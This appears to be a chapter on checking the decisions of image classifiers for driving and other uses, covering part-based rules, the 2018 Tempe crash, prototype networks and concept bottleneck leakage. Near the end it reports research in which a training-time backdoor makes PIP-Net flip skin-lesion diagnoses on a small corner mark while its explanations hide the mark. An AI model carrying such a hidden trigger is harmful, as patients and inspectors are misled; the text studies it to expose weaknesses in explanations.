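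Even these definitions leave some choices open. A country may use yellow diamonds instead of triangles for its warning signs, and its stop sign may be either a red octagon or a circle containing a complete give-way sign. A warning about wild animals should show the animal drivers meet most often in that place, and the treaty does not list the possible animals. *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the treaty, would tighten the definitions by picturing the permitted variants of each sign and defining the stop sign only as an octagon.

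A rule about parts that works for one country's signs can fail for another's. Costa de Araujo and colleagues require every report to contain exactly one shape, which works for German signs. In a country where stop signs are a circle with a triangle inside, a detector that correctly reported both shapes would set off a false alarm.

### Cyclists and pedestrians

"Cyclist" is an everyday category with no design specification, and philosophers and psychologists have long doubted that such categories have strict definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for conditions that every game meets and kept finding exceptions. For example, many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall wins nothing. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat categories as graded, so they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Salay and Czarnecki, who review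 this work, report that psychologists now think people combine rules, typical examples and remembered cases to categorize things.

The law does define pedestrians. The *Arizona Revised Statutes* define a pedestrian as "any person afoot" and generally count wheelchair users as pedestrians too. A person riding a bicycle on an Arizona road has the same duties as a driver, according to Justia's *28-812 Applicability of traffic laws to bicycle riders* (2010). In Vancouver, Washington, the Vancouver Municipal Code's *7.16.020 Definitions* (2015) counts people using any human-powered conveyance except a bicycle as pedestrians. All these definitions depend on what the person is doing. A cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle becomes a pedestrian, although both have the same parts as before.

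Suppose an engineer defines a cyclist as a person on a saddle above two wheels. This leaves out people on recumbent cycles, who lean back in a seat with the pedals in front of them. Changing the definition to "a person with wheels" would include them, but also wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles.

The features that Salay and Czarnecki list for a cyclist, such as wheels and the rider's own effort, would also fit someone propelling their own wheelchair. Their list ends with "etc.", so they do not present it as complete. To verify a rule, an engineer would have to replace the "etc." with the missing conditions.

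Hidden parts cause a different problem. If a parked car hides everything below a pedestrian's shoulders, the person is still plainly a pedestrian, but a rule that requires legs will reject them. If the engineer relaxes the rule to accept a head and shoulders, it will also accept a cyclist whose bicycle is behind the car. Both classes then have the same visible parts, so no rule based only on those parts can separate them.

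### How different the lists need to be

Even when every class has its own list of parts, the lists may be too similar for a program to catch the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector's report differs from the correct list in at most d places, counting both missed parts and falsely reported ones. If the lists of any two classes differ in at least d + 1 places, a faulty report cannot match another class's list, so a program that accepts only reports matching a class's list will raise an alarm.

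If two objects' part lists differ in d places or fewer, d or fewer errors can turn one list into the other. The report is then identical to a correct report of the wrong object, so no consistency rule can detect the mistake. Detecting up to d errors therefore requires every two lists to differ in at least d + 1 places. Correcting them requires a difference of at least 2d + 1 places, so that the true list is always the closest one to the report.

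The guarantee depends on the most similar pair of classes, so Biederman's estimate that known objects use only about one in 5,000 possible descriptions does little to support it.

The yield sign, the roadwork sign and the sign that closes a road to all vehicles all have white grounds and red borders. The yield sign is a triangle, the roadwork sign is a triangle with a construction symbol, and the road-closure sign is a blank disc. The table shows in how many places their part lists differ, first with a single part called "triangle" and then with separate parts for triangles pointing up and down.

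| Pair of signs | One "triangle" part | Separate parts for up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Yield and roadwork | 1 | 3 |
| Yield and closed road | 2 | 2 |
| Roadwork and closed road | 3 | 3 |
| Number of errors always detected | 0 | 1 |

The separate parts that Heidemann and colleagues introduced distinguish the two signs that the German sign recogniser confused, but the yield and closed-road signs still differ in only two parts. Adding a part called "straight sides" would raise the smallest difference between any two signs to three parts, so the program could detect any two errors.

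These numbers can be misleading because one mistake may produce several errors. A detector that mistakes a triangle for a circle misses one part and falsely reports another, which is enough to turn the yield sign into the closed-road sign. Warning signs have the same weakness. The roadwork and children signs differ only in their symbols, so confusing them causes both errors needed to turn one list into the other. Engineers could divide the symbols into smaller parts, such as a shovel, but the detector would then have to detect a shovel on a distant sign.

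The condition is easier to meet if the detector sometimes misses parts but never reports false ones. Missed parts can only shorten a list, so it is enough that no class's list contains all of another's. Defining a separate part for each of the two triangles achieves this for the yield and roadwork signs.

Cyclists and pedestrians do not meet even this easier condition if the lists contain only body parts and bicycle parts. A cyclist has all the parts of a pedestrian plus those of a bicycle, so a report that misses the bicycle describes a pedestrian. The designers of the yield sign could turn its triangle upside down to make it distinct, but engineers cannot redesign pedestrians, so they have to find a part that pedestrians have and cyclists lack. Feet on the ground might distinguish pedestrians from moving cyclists, but not from a cyclist who has stopped at a traffic light.

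### Choosing parts for a thousand kinds of object

Li and colleagues chose parts for each of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For 90 kinds, they kept the parts from an earlier dataset. For the rest, they began with Wikidata, a public database, which divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, they asked volunteers which parts seemed important for recognising the object. The volunteers thought a head, body, feet and tail were enough for most four-legged animals, but a ram also needed horns. A flatworm was too hard to divide, so its only part is the whole flatworm.

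The researchers chose some parts for convenience. They wanted roughly three to eight parts for each kind of object, and they divided the stick of a maraca into a joint and a handle. A guitar's strings overlap its fingerboard, so they labelled only the fingerboard. The earlier dataset had divided cars into side mirrors, bodies and tyres, but Li and colleagues replaced these with windows, wheels and five sides: front, back, left, right and top. An ordinary photograph cannot show all five sides at once, so a rule that required every listed part would reject every car.

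These are sensible choices for training a network, as the dataset was meant to do, but they do not define the objects. Cats and dogs both have a head, body, feet and tail. The dataset distinguishes them by treating a cat's head and a dog's head as different parts, so the two lists differ in eight places. But a detector must recognise the cat before it can report a cat's head, so a detector that mistakes a cat for a dog will probably get all eight wrong.

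About 46% of the images had only one or two labelled part regions, and another 45% had three or four. These figures do not distinguish simple objects from objects with parts out of view. Either way, a rule that required three different parts would fail on nearly half of the images, even with perfect detectors.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to work out how the system had classified her.

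| Seconds before impact | Class | Where the system expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
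| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's self-driving system had a class for pedestrians but never put the woman it hit in that class. Each time it changed her class, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for a second because Uber had been worried about false alarms. The backup operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

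Uber's system did not use part rules and the NTSB did not assess them, so we can only reason about whether they would have helped. A rule that classified any person with a bicycle as a cyclist probably would not have helped, because the system expected cyclists to follow their lane. A rule that required feet on pedals could have ruled out "cyclist", but only if the detectors could find feet and pedals at night from about 100 metres. The woman was also between the car and the bicycle, so her body would have hidden some of it. An alarm for any change of class would have gone off within half a second of the first detection, but that check does not need parts.

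A less ambitious rule based on parts looks more promising. Whenever the system detected any part of a person, it could plan for someone who might move in any direction. This rule would not need a definition of pedestrians or cyclists, and it would also cover wheelchair users. It would still depend on the system detecting a leg or a head, and the car would often slow down for people who were not going to cross. Uber would also have had to let the car brake when the rule applied.

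After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer held back braking. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested the changes together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from classifying her correctly. Correct classification might not have been enough with the old software, because it did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had tracked the person consistently as a pedestrian.

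### What looser definitions cost

A part rule can give each part a score instead of strictly defining the class, which suits Rosch's finding that categories are graded. Suppose wheels are worth two points, feet on pedals two and a sitting posture one, and the system reports a cyclist at three points or more. The woman in Tempe would score two, so the rule would correctly reject "cyclist". A cyclist whose feet are out of view and a wheelchair user would both score three. The system reports the same parts for both, so changing the scores or the threshold cannot separate them.

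The system could instead output a credible set, as Salay and Czarnecki propose, such as "cyclist or pedestrian". The guarantee then changes from "the label is right whenever the parts are right" to "the right class is in the set at least 95% of the time", provided the probabilities are accurate.

Engineers can also add exceptions, such as "a person with wheels is a cyclist, unless the wheels belong to a wheelchair". Each exception needs its own detector, and if that detector misses the wheelchair, the system will again classify the person as a cyclist. Exceptions and alternative lists of parts can also reduce the smallest difference between classes. Every list for a cyclist must differ enough from every list for a pedestrian, so adding a list for recumbent cycles can reduce that difference but never increase it. The guarantee covers only the exceptions that someone has thought of. Salay and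 Czarnecki acknowledge a similar limit in their design, which would catch one of their examples of a false cyclist only if it had a separate class for "BicycleRide".

Restricting the definition to one setting makes it less general but preserves most of the guarantee. For example, a list of parts that defines a German roadwork sign does not have to work in countries where such signs are yellow diamonds. But the proof then applies only while the car is in that setting, so something has to check that it is. The setting can also change, since the Vienna Convention lets a country switch to another permitted model of warning sign or stop sign with six months' notice.

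A narrow setting can still contain things that a system's designers did not plan for. Uber's system worked only on routes Uber had already mapped, and its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The speed, road and weather on the night of the crash were within Uber's limits for the system. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained the operators to expect these crossings but did not design the system to account for them.

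## Whether a learned prototype shows the real reason for a decision

A prototype network classifies an image by scoring how closely its patches resemble learned example patches, called prototypes. It learns the prototypes from photographs labelled only by class, so engineers don't have to define a cyclist by its parts or outline wheels by hand. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* and tested mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

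### How a prototype network classifies a bird

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch z by a list of numbers, called its features.
2. Each stored prototype p is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance from every patch to every prototype, d² = ‖z − p‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
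3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). A small distance gives a high score, and the tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up, so the total for species k is Σⱼ wₖⱼ · sⱼ. The species with the highest total is the answer.

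Each species has ten prototypes. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and the last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero.

Before that stage, a step called projection replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from the training photographs of its species. Each prototype then corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at, such as the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow. To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest-scoring 5%.

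Suppose a network has only two prototypes, the heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow, and ε is 0.0001. The table shows invented distances for three patches from a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow.

| Patch | Squared distance to clay-coloured head | Score | Squared distance to Brewer's head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Wing | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
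| Branch | 4.00 | 0.22 | 5.00 | 0.18 |

The highest scores are 3.93 and 1.47, both from the head. With the starting weights, the clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47, or about 3.2, and the Brewer's sparrow gets 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93, or about −0.5.

### What an expert could check

An expert can look through the ten prototypes for a species before anyone uses the network, then see which patch matched each prototype in a given decision and how much the match counted. When ProtoPNet identified a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a head prototype and its wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype. Chen and colleagues stress that the network adds up these scores to reach its decision, whereas many other explanations come from a separate analysis afterward. Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same image networks without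 them.

The weighted sum is the part rule, which is easy to check. Everything before it is the part detector, which outputs scores for unnamed pictures. Engineers can measure the German sign recogniser's recall for triangles, but they can't calculate recall for a prototype until someone decides what its picture stands for. A picture of a blue wing might stand for wings, the colour blue or a pattern of feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to settle such questions by adding an explanation of what each prototype responds to.

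The prototype pictures can also mislead, because a score may depend on pixels outside the displayed patch, and the model may compute similar features for two patches that don't look alike to a person.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the photograph

Each patch in the grid covers one forty-ninth of the photograph, but its features depend on a much larger area, called the receptive field. Among the networks that *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) examined, the smallest average receptive field covered about 70% of the image. The score for a box around a bird's head can therefore depend partly on the wings or the background.

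In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prototype's score depends only on the part of the image it appears to match. They drew a box around the strongest match in each test photograph, then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, no such change could exist. For ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. For three other prototype networks, the score fell by between 3.4% and 11.2%. Because the changes were designed to lower the score, these results show that pixels outside the box can affect it, but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph.

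Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this more directly in *Keeping Parts Honest*, using vision transformers, a newer type of image network in which every patch exchanges information with every other. One of the designs they studied, from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* by Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), builds its prototypes from the features of large pretrained models. Tomczyk and colleagues took each region that a network uses in its explanations and ran it through the network with the rest of the image removed. The table shows the accuracy on the 200 bird species.

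| Network | Whole image | Regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The last column matters because a network never trained on isolated regions might fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer recovered almost completely, so its regions did contain enough evidence to identify most birds, even though the original network had not learned to rely on them alone. The first three networks recovered much less.

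In the reverse test, the researchers covered a region with a plain colour and left the rest of the image unchanged. On average, the five networks still gave the covered region 66% to 86% of its original evidence. The vision-language models made a similar mistake when they reported engines on an aeroplane after the engines had been edited out. An expert who sees a high score for a bird's head therefore cannot conclude that the network would have noticed if the head were missing.

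### Keeping each score inside its patch

One remedy is to shrink the receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* limits it directly, and *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses BagNet, a network that classifies images from small patches. The displayed box can then match the pixels that produced the score much more closely, but making the receptive field too small can reduce accuracy.

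Sacha and colleagues kept the original designs and changed the training. They hid random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if a prototype's scores changed when everything outside its matched region was removed. In their test, ProtoPNet's score then fell by 1.7% instead of 23.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. The same approach helped another network, ProtoPool, only slightly, reducing the fall in its score from 11.2% to 8.4%.

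Tomczyk and colleagues built a network, IsoPartFormer, that calculates each part's contribution from that part's pixels alone. It divides the object into up to six parts and also scores each pair of parts, because some evidence depends on how two parts go together. The total for a class is exactly the sum of the part and pair scores. The largest version identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% when all the parts could exchange information.

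This seems to solve the problem of misplaced evidence. Covering a part with a plain colour removed all but 5.9% of its evidence, and the rest came from the coloured area itself. The contribution claimed for a part also predicted the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (where 1 is a perfect match in order), compared with at most 0.34 for the other networks. When the researchers replaced a part with the same part from an object of another class, that part's score favoured the new class in 57% to 80% of cases, while the scores of the other parts hardly changed.

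The guarantee applies only after the network has divided the image into parts, so it does not cover mistakes in the boundaries between them. The parts also have no names, and a person still has to judge whether a high score means that two heads look alike.

### Patches that look alike only to the network

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested an earlier prototype network on handwritten digits in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. The network compared each digit with 15 whole-image prototypes. The researchers altered a 2 so that its closest prototype was a 0. The network still answered "2", so its explanation was that the image was a 2 because it looked most like a 0. The weights in the last step were fixed, but the alteration changed the distances they multiplied. In the terms used for the sign recogniser, the part detector was unreliable even though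 the part rule was sound.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in ProtoPNet. They changed each colour value in selected areas of a bird photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people could not see. A prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the belly in the altered one, with a higher score. The network still named the right species.

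To measure how often this worked, they took 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly and tried to move the match for each of the five strongest prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five scored higher in a new place than in its old one. They then repeated the test on adversarially trained networks. The table also gives robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a network still classified correctly after changes of the same size designed to cause a misclassification.

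| Image network and training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by about two-thirds but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The criterion for a successful attack is fairly easy to meet, since only one of five matches has to move, and a move from the head to the neck would probably count as much as one from the head to the belly. Even so, an expert should not treat a sensible-looking match as evidence that nobody has tampered with an image.

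Hoffmann and colleagues also ran an experiment without an attacker. They chose half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEG files, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. Compression leaves faint marks that people barely notice. When the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, the three networks were right 80% to 82% of the time. On the original test photographs, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%, and prototype scores dropped sharply for patches that looked almost the same to a person.

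The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but their explanations showed only heads and wings. An expert could have approved every prototype without learning that the decisions depended on the file format. Compressing random training photographs from all species largely fixed the problem with accuracy, raising it to between 76% and 78% on the original test photographs. The scores also became steadier, though not completely steady. But engineers can use this remedy only if they already suspect compression.

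Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a reason for caution, but accept that prototypes are often useful. Chen and colleagues had found that the patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the yellow stripe on a warbler's wing. This is good evidence about ordinary photographs, but it does not rule out hidden cues that those photographs share. Guarantees about prototype scores, such as those in *Beyond L2* (2026), are limited in the same way, because they do not establish that the part a prototype appears to represent, such as a bird's head, is present.

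Zheng and colleagues suggested a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly features can change as the image changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies this to prototype networks. Adversarial training may also have smaller drawbacks on other tasks. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), adversarial training made a bird-song classifier's prototypes more stable and improved its performance on recordings unlike those used in training.

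### Birds explained by cars

A network can recognise birds almost as accurately with prototypes taken from photographs of cars. If the pictures of its prototypes explained how it recognises birds, this replacement ought to ruin its accuracy. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT to recognise the 200 bird species, then replaced its bird prototypes with the features of patches from car photographs and adjusted the network to suit them. The best version was right 87.2% of the time with bird prototypes and 85.7% with car prototypes. The smallest version lost more, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%.

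The altered network's explanations matched parts of birds to parts of cars. It identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue feathers matched blue paintwork.

The replacement worked because the network uses a prototype's features, not its picture. A car patch can have features that help separate one bird from another, and the final weights can adjust to whatever the patch contributes. This shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes make sense, though it does not prove that the original bird prototypes were misleading.

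Anyone looking through the prototypes would notice the cars, so a less obvious replacement is more worrying. With patches from bird species the network had not been trained to recognise, the best version was right 85.6% of the time, and a person might easily accept those patches as reasonable. Baniecki and Biecek, who ran this test, warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to find a resemblance because one is looking for it.

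Some designs, such as PIP-Net, have no projection step, so nobody can replace their prototypes in this way. But Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls PIP-Net's training can teach it to change its answer when a small mark appears in the corner of an image. In one version that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, the mark changed the answer in 91% of cases, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The explanations often highlighted plausible areas of skin and left out the mark. Inspecting the prototypes in advance would not reveal the problem, because the images used to display them contain no marks.

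The researchers also gave photographs of birds to PIP-Net models trained on skin lesions and bone x-rays. The models classed about 65% of the photographs as similar to their training images, and always gave an answer. Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottleneck models may be safer because their concepts have fixed names and labels, but nobody had yet tested those models with hidden marks.

### Whether people can use the explanations

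Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 33 people used explanations to choose a bird's species from four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 39.4% of the time with ProtoViT's explanations, 43.4% with IsoPartFormer's and 40.4% with Grad-CAM, which only highlights influential areas of an image. When they tried to predict the network's own answer, they succeeded 46.5% of the time with ProtoViT, 51.5% with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. These differences are only suggestive with so few people, but prototypes seem to help more with predicting the network's answer than with identifying the bird.

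Other studies test whether each prototype stands for one recognisable thing. In *Tell me why* (2025), people looked at 50 random examples for each prototype of a classifier built on large pretrained models. On average, 86% of the examples fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "beak". In *DisParQ* (2026), 40 people answered each of three versions of a survey, and they rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to split inconsistent prototypes into separate concepts.

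A prototype that consistently matches the same part is easier to interpret, but it may not show the real reason for a decision. It could match a bird's head in every photograph while most of its score came from the rest of the bird. Many researchers do not test explanations with people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), for example, uses automatic measures of visual similarity because collecting human judgements was not feasible. Engineers can at least check whether a displayed part matters by covering it and seeing whether the prototype's score falls, which requires neither a survey nor labelled parts.

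## Whether a concept score carries only its concept

Unlike prototypes, the scores in a concept bottleneck model have names, so engineers can compare each score with labelled photographs. They usually treat the score as a yes or a no in this comparison, but the part rule receives the exact number. That number may contain information about the class that has nothing to do with the concept, which researchers call leakage.

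### How a correct report can give away the class

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains leakage with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so a part rule that receives only those two concepts should be unable to tell a cat from a dog. The invented scores in the table would let it do so.

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Rounded scores |
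|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.09 | 1, 1 |
| Dog | 0.62 | 0.71 | −0.09 | 1, 1 |

A person would read both reports as "fur and a tail", and both would be correct. But if the detector always scores fur higher for cats and tails higher for dogs, the part rule can label every photograph correctly by comparing the two scores, so the presence of fur and a tail isn't the reason for the label.

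*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact scores ĉ add about the label y for someone who already has the rounded scores c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the rounded scores leave one bit of uncertainty and the exact scores leave none. The leakage is therefore one bit, which is all the information needed to decide between cat and dog.

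### How the training method affects leakage

Independent training leaves the least room for leakage, because the part rule isn't trained on the detector's scores and so can't be fitted to whatever a score of 0.62 might indicate. In sequential training, the rule is trained on those scores and can fit any pattern in them. Joint training leaves the most room, because it can improve label predictions by putting class information into the scores.

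Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. One concept gives fairly little information about how severe the arthritis is, so the grades should get much worse if the score carries only that concept. They trained a model for each of the ten concepts and compared each model with a rule given the concept's true value. The table averages the results for the ten concepts.

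| Training | Typical error with one concept | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Rule given the true values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than a rule using only that concept's true value could. Most of the information it passed through the "bone spurs" entry, for example, must have been about something other than whether bone spurs were present. The independently trained model performed close to the true-value rule, as expected.

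Sequential training looks nearly as safe in this table, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a case where it leaks badly. They trained a detector on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

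Nobody had trained the detector to help with that task. A confidence score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, so some digits get a slightly less confident "not a four" than others. The scores differ enough between odd and even digits for the second network to use the difference.

In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. Half the time, those two have the same value and determine the label. Otherwise the label depends entirely on the missing concept, so a rule that uses only the two given concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. The model was right more than 90% of the time because its two scores also carried information about the third concept.

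*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to measure leakage, which it defines as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy the true concepts allow. In this example, leakage is at least 15 percentage points. The measure is easy to understand, but engineers can use it only if they can work out that best accuracy.

### What rounding removes and what it costs

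Rounding each score to 0 or 1 erases the difference between 0.62 and 0.71, so it removes all the leakage in the cat and dog example. But a long list of ones and zeros can still carry more information than the concept names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts, each of which divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 into two groups by an arbitrary formula. A network then used these concepts to decide whether a digit was even.

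| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with zeros and ones | Accuracy with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and a similar network that saw the whole image was right 99% of the time. Enough arbitrary yes-or-no answers narrow down what the image looks like. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for exact scores. If a simple rule can separate the classes using d image features, a simple rule can usually still separate them using scores for random concepts, provided the number of concepts is roughly proportional to d. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of smaller decisions, which would need many more random concepts to do the same.

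A detector could also use wrong entries as a code. Six entries of 0 or 1 have 64 combinations, enough to identify each of the 43 German signs. Engineers would notice such a code if they compared every entry with the photograph, but not if they looked only at the labels.

Havasi and colleagues compared several designs on the 200 bird species to measure the effect of rounding. The first column gives the share of photographs for which the model got all 112 concepts right. Smaller values of λ give the concepts less weight in joint training.

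| Scores and training | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Exact, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Exact, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Exact, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Exact, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Zeros and ones | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Zeros and ones, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model predicted the right species for 82.1% of the photographs but produced a fully correct description for only about one in a thousand. The models whose concept scores were zeros and ones came within a few points of the best accuracy, but the comparison favors them because Havasi and colleagues gave them a larger network as their part rule.

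The last row comes from a design that predicts each concept using the ones before it, so it can learn, for instance, that nothing has both fur and scales. Its high concept accuracy may overstate how well it recognizes individual concepts, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset. A network that identifies the species from the first few concepts can fill in the rest. That would explain why the two figures in that row are almost equal.

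Rounding also throws away the detector's legitimate uncertainty. A score of 0.51 for a construction symbol should make a car more cautious than a score of 0.99, but rounding turns both into 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) therefore looks for ways to reduce leakage without losing this information.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will be too inaccurate for people to want it. An independently trained model with only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts about equally well.

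The extra numbers did not seem to change how the model used the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that the part rule weighted most. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as two independently trained models shared. The overlap was 2.0 without an additional training step that replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values and rewarded correct labels.

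This is a good case for leakage when people use a system for its accuracy and need only a partial explanation of its decisions. It is much weaker when engineers want to verify those decisions, because they can run a part rule on every correct list of 22 concepts but not on 500 unnamed numbers, any of which might change the label.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a system is checkable either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than true ones do. A basic concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a range of possible values, scored 0.108. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

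### Whether a score depends on the right part of the image

A score can also be free of leakage and still depend on the wrong part of the image. Suppose a detector predicts a bird's tail colour from its head. The score may carry no more information about the species than the true tail colour would, but it isn't based on the tail. A detector respects locality if its score for a concept depends only on the region of the image where the concept is.

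Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this problem using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The researchers caution that saliency maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Hiding the part is a more direct test. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the image region for one concept and measured how much that concept's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured the change in the same score when they blacked out the region for an unrelated concept. If a detector respects locality, its score should change a lot when its own region is covered and hardly at all when the unrelated region is covered.

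| Images | Change after covering the concept's own region | Change after covering an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On the birds, which part the researchers covered made almost no difference. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour after they blacked out the tail.

The simple shapes show that detectors can do much better. Each picture had a triangle or a square in each of several positions, and the shape in one position gave no clue to the others, so to identify a shape the detector had to use the part of the picture that contained it. Raman and colleagues also prove that when other concepts predict a concept well enough, a detector can achieve a low error rate on it without using any direct evidence of it.

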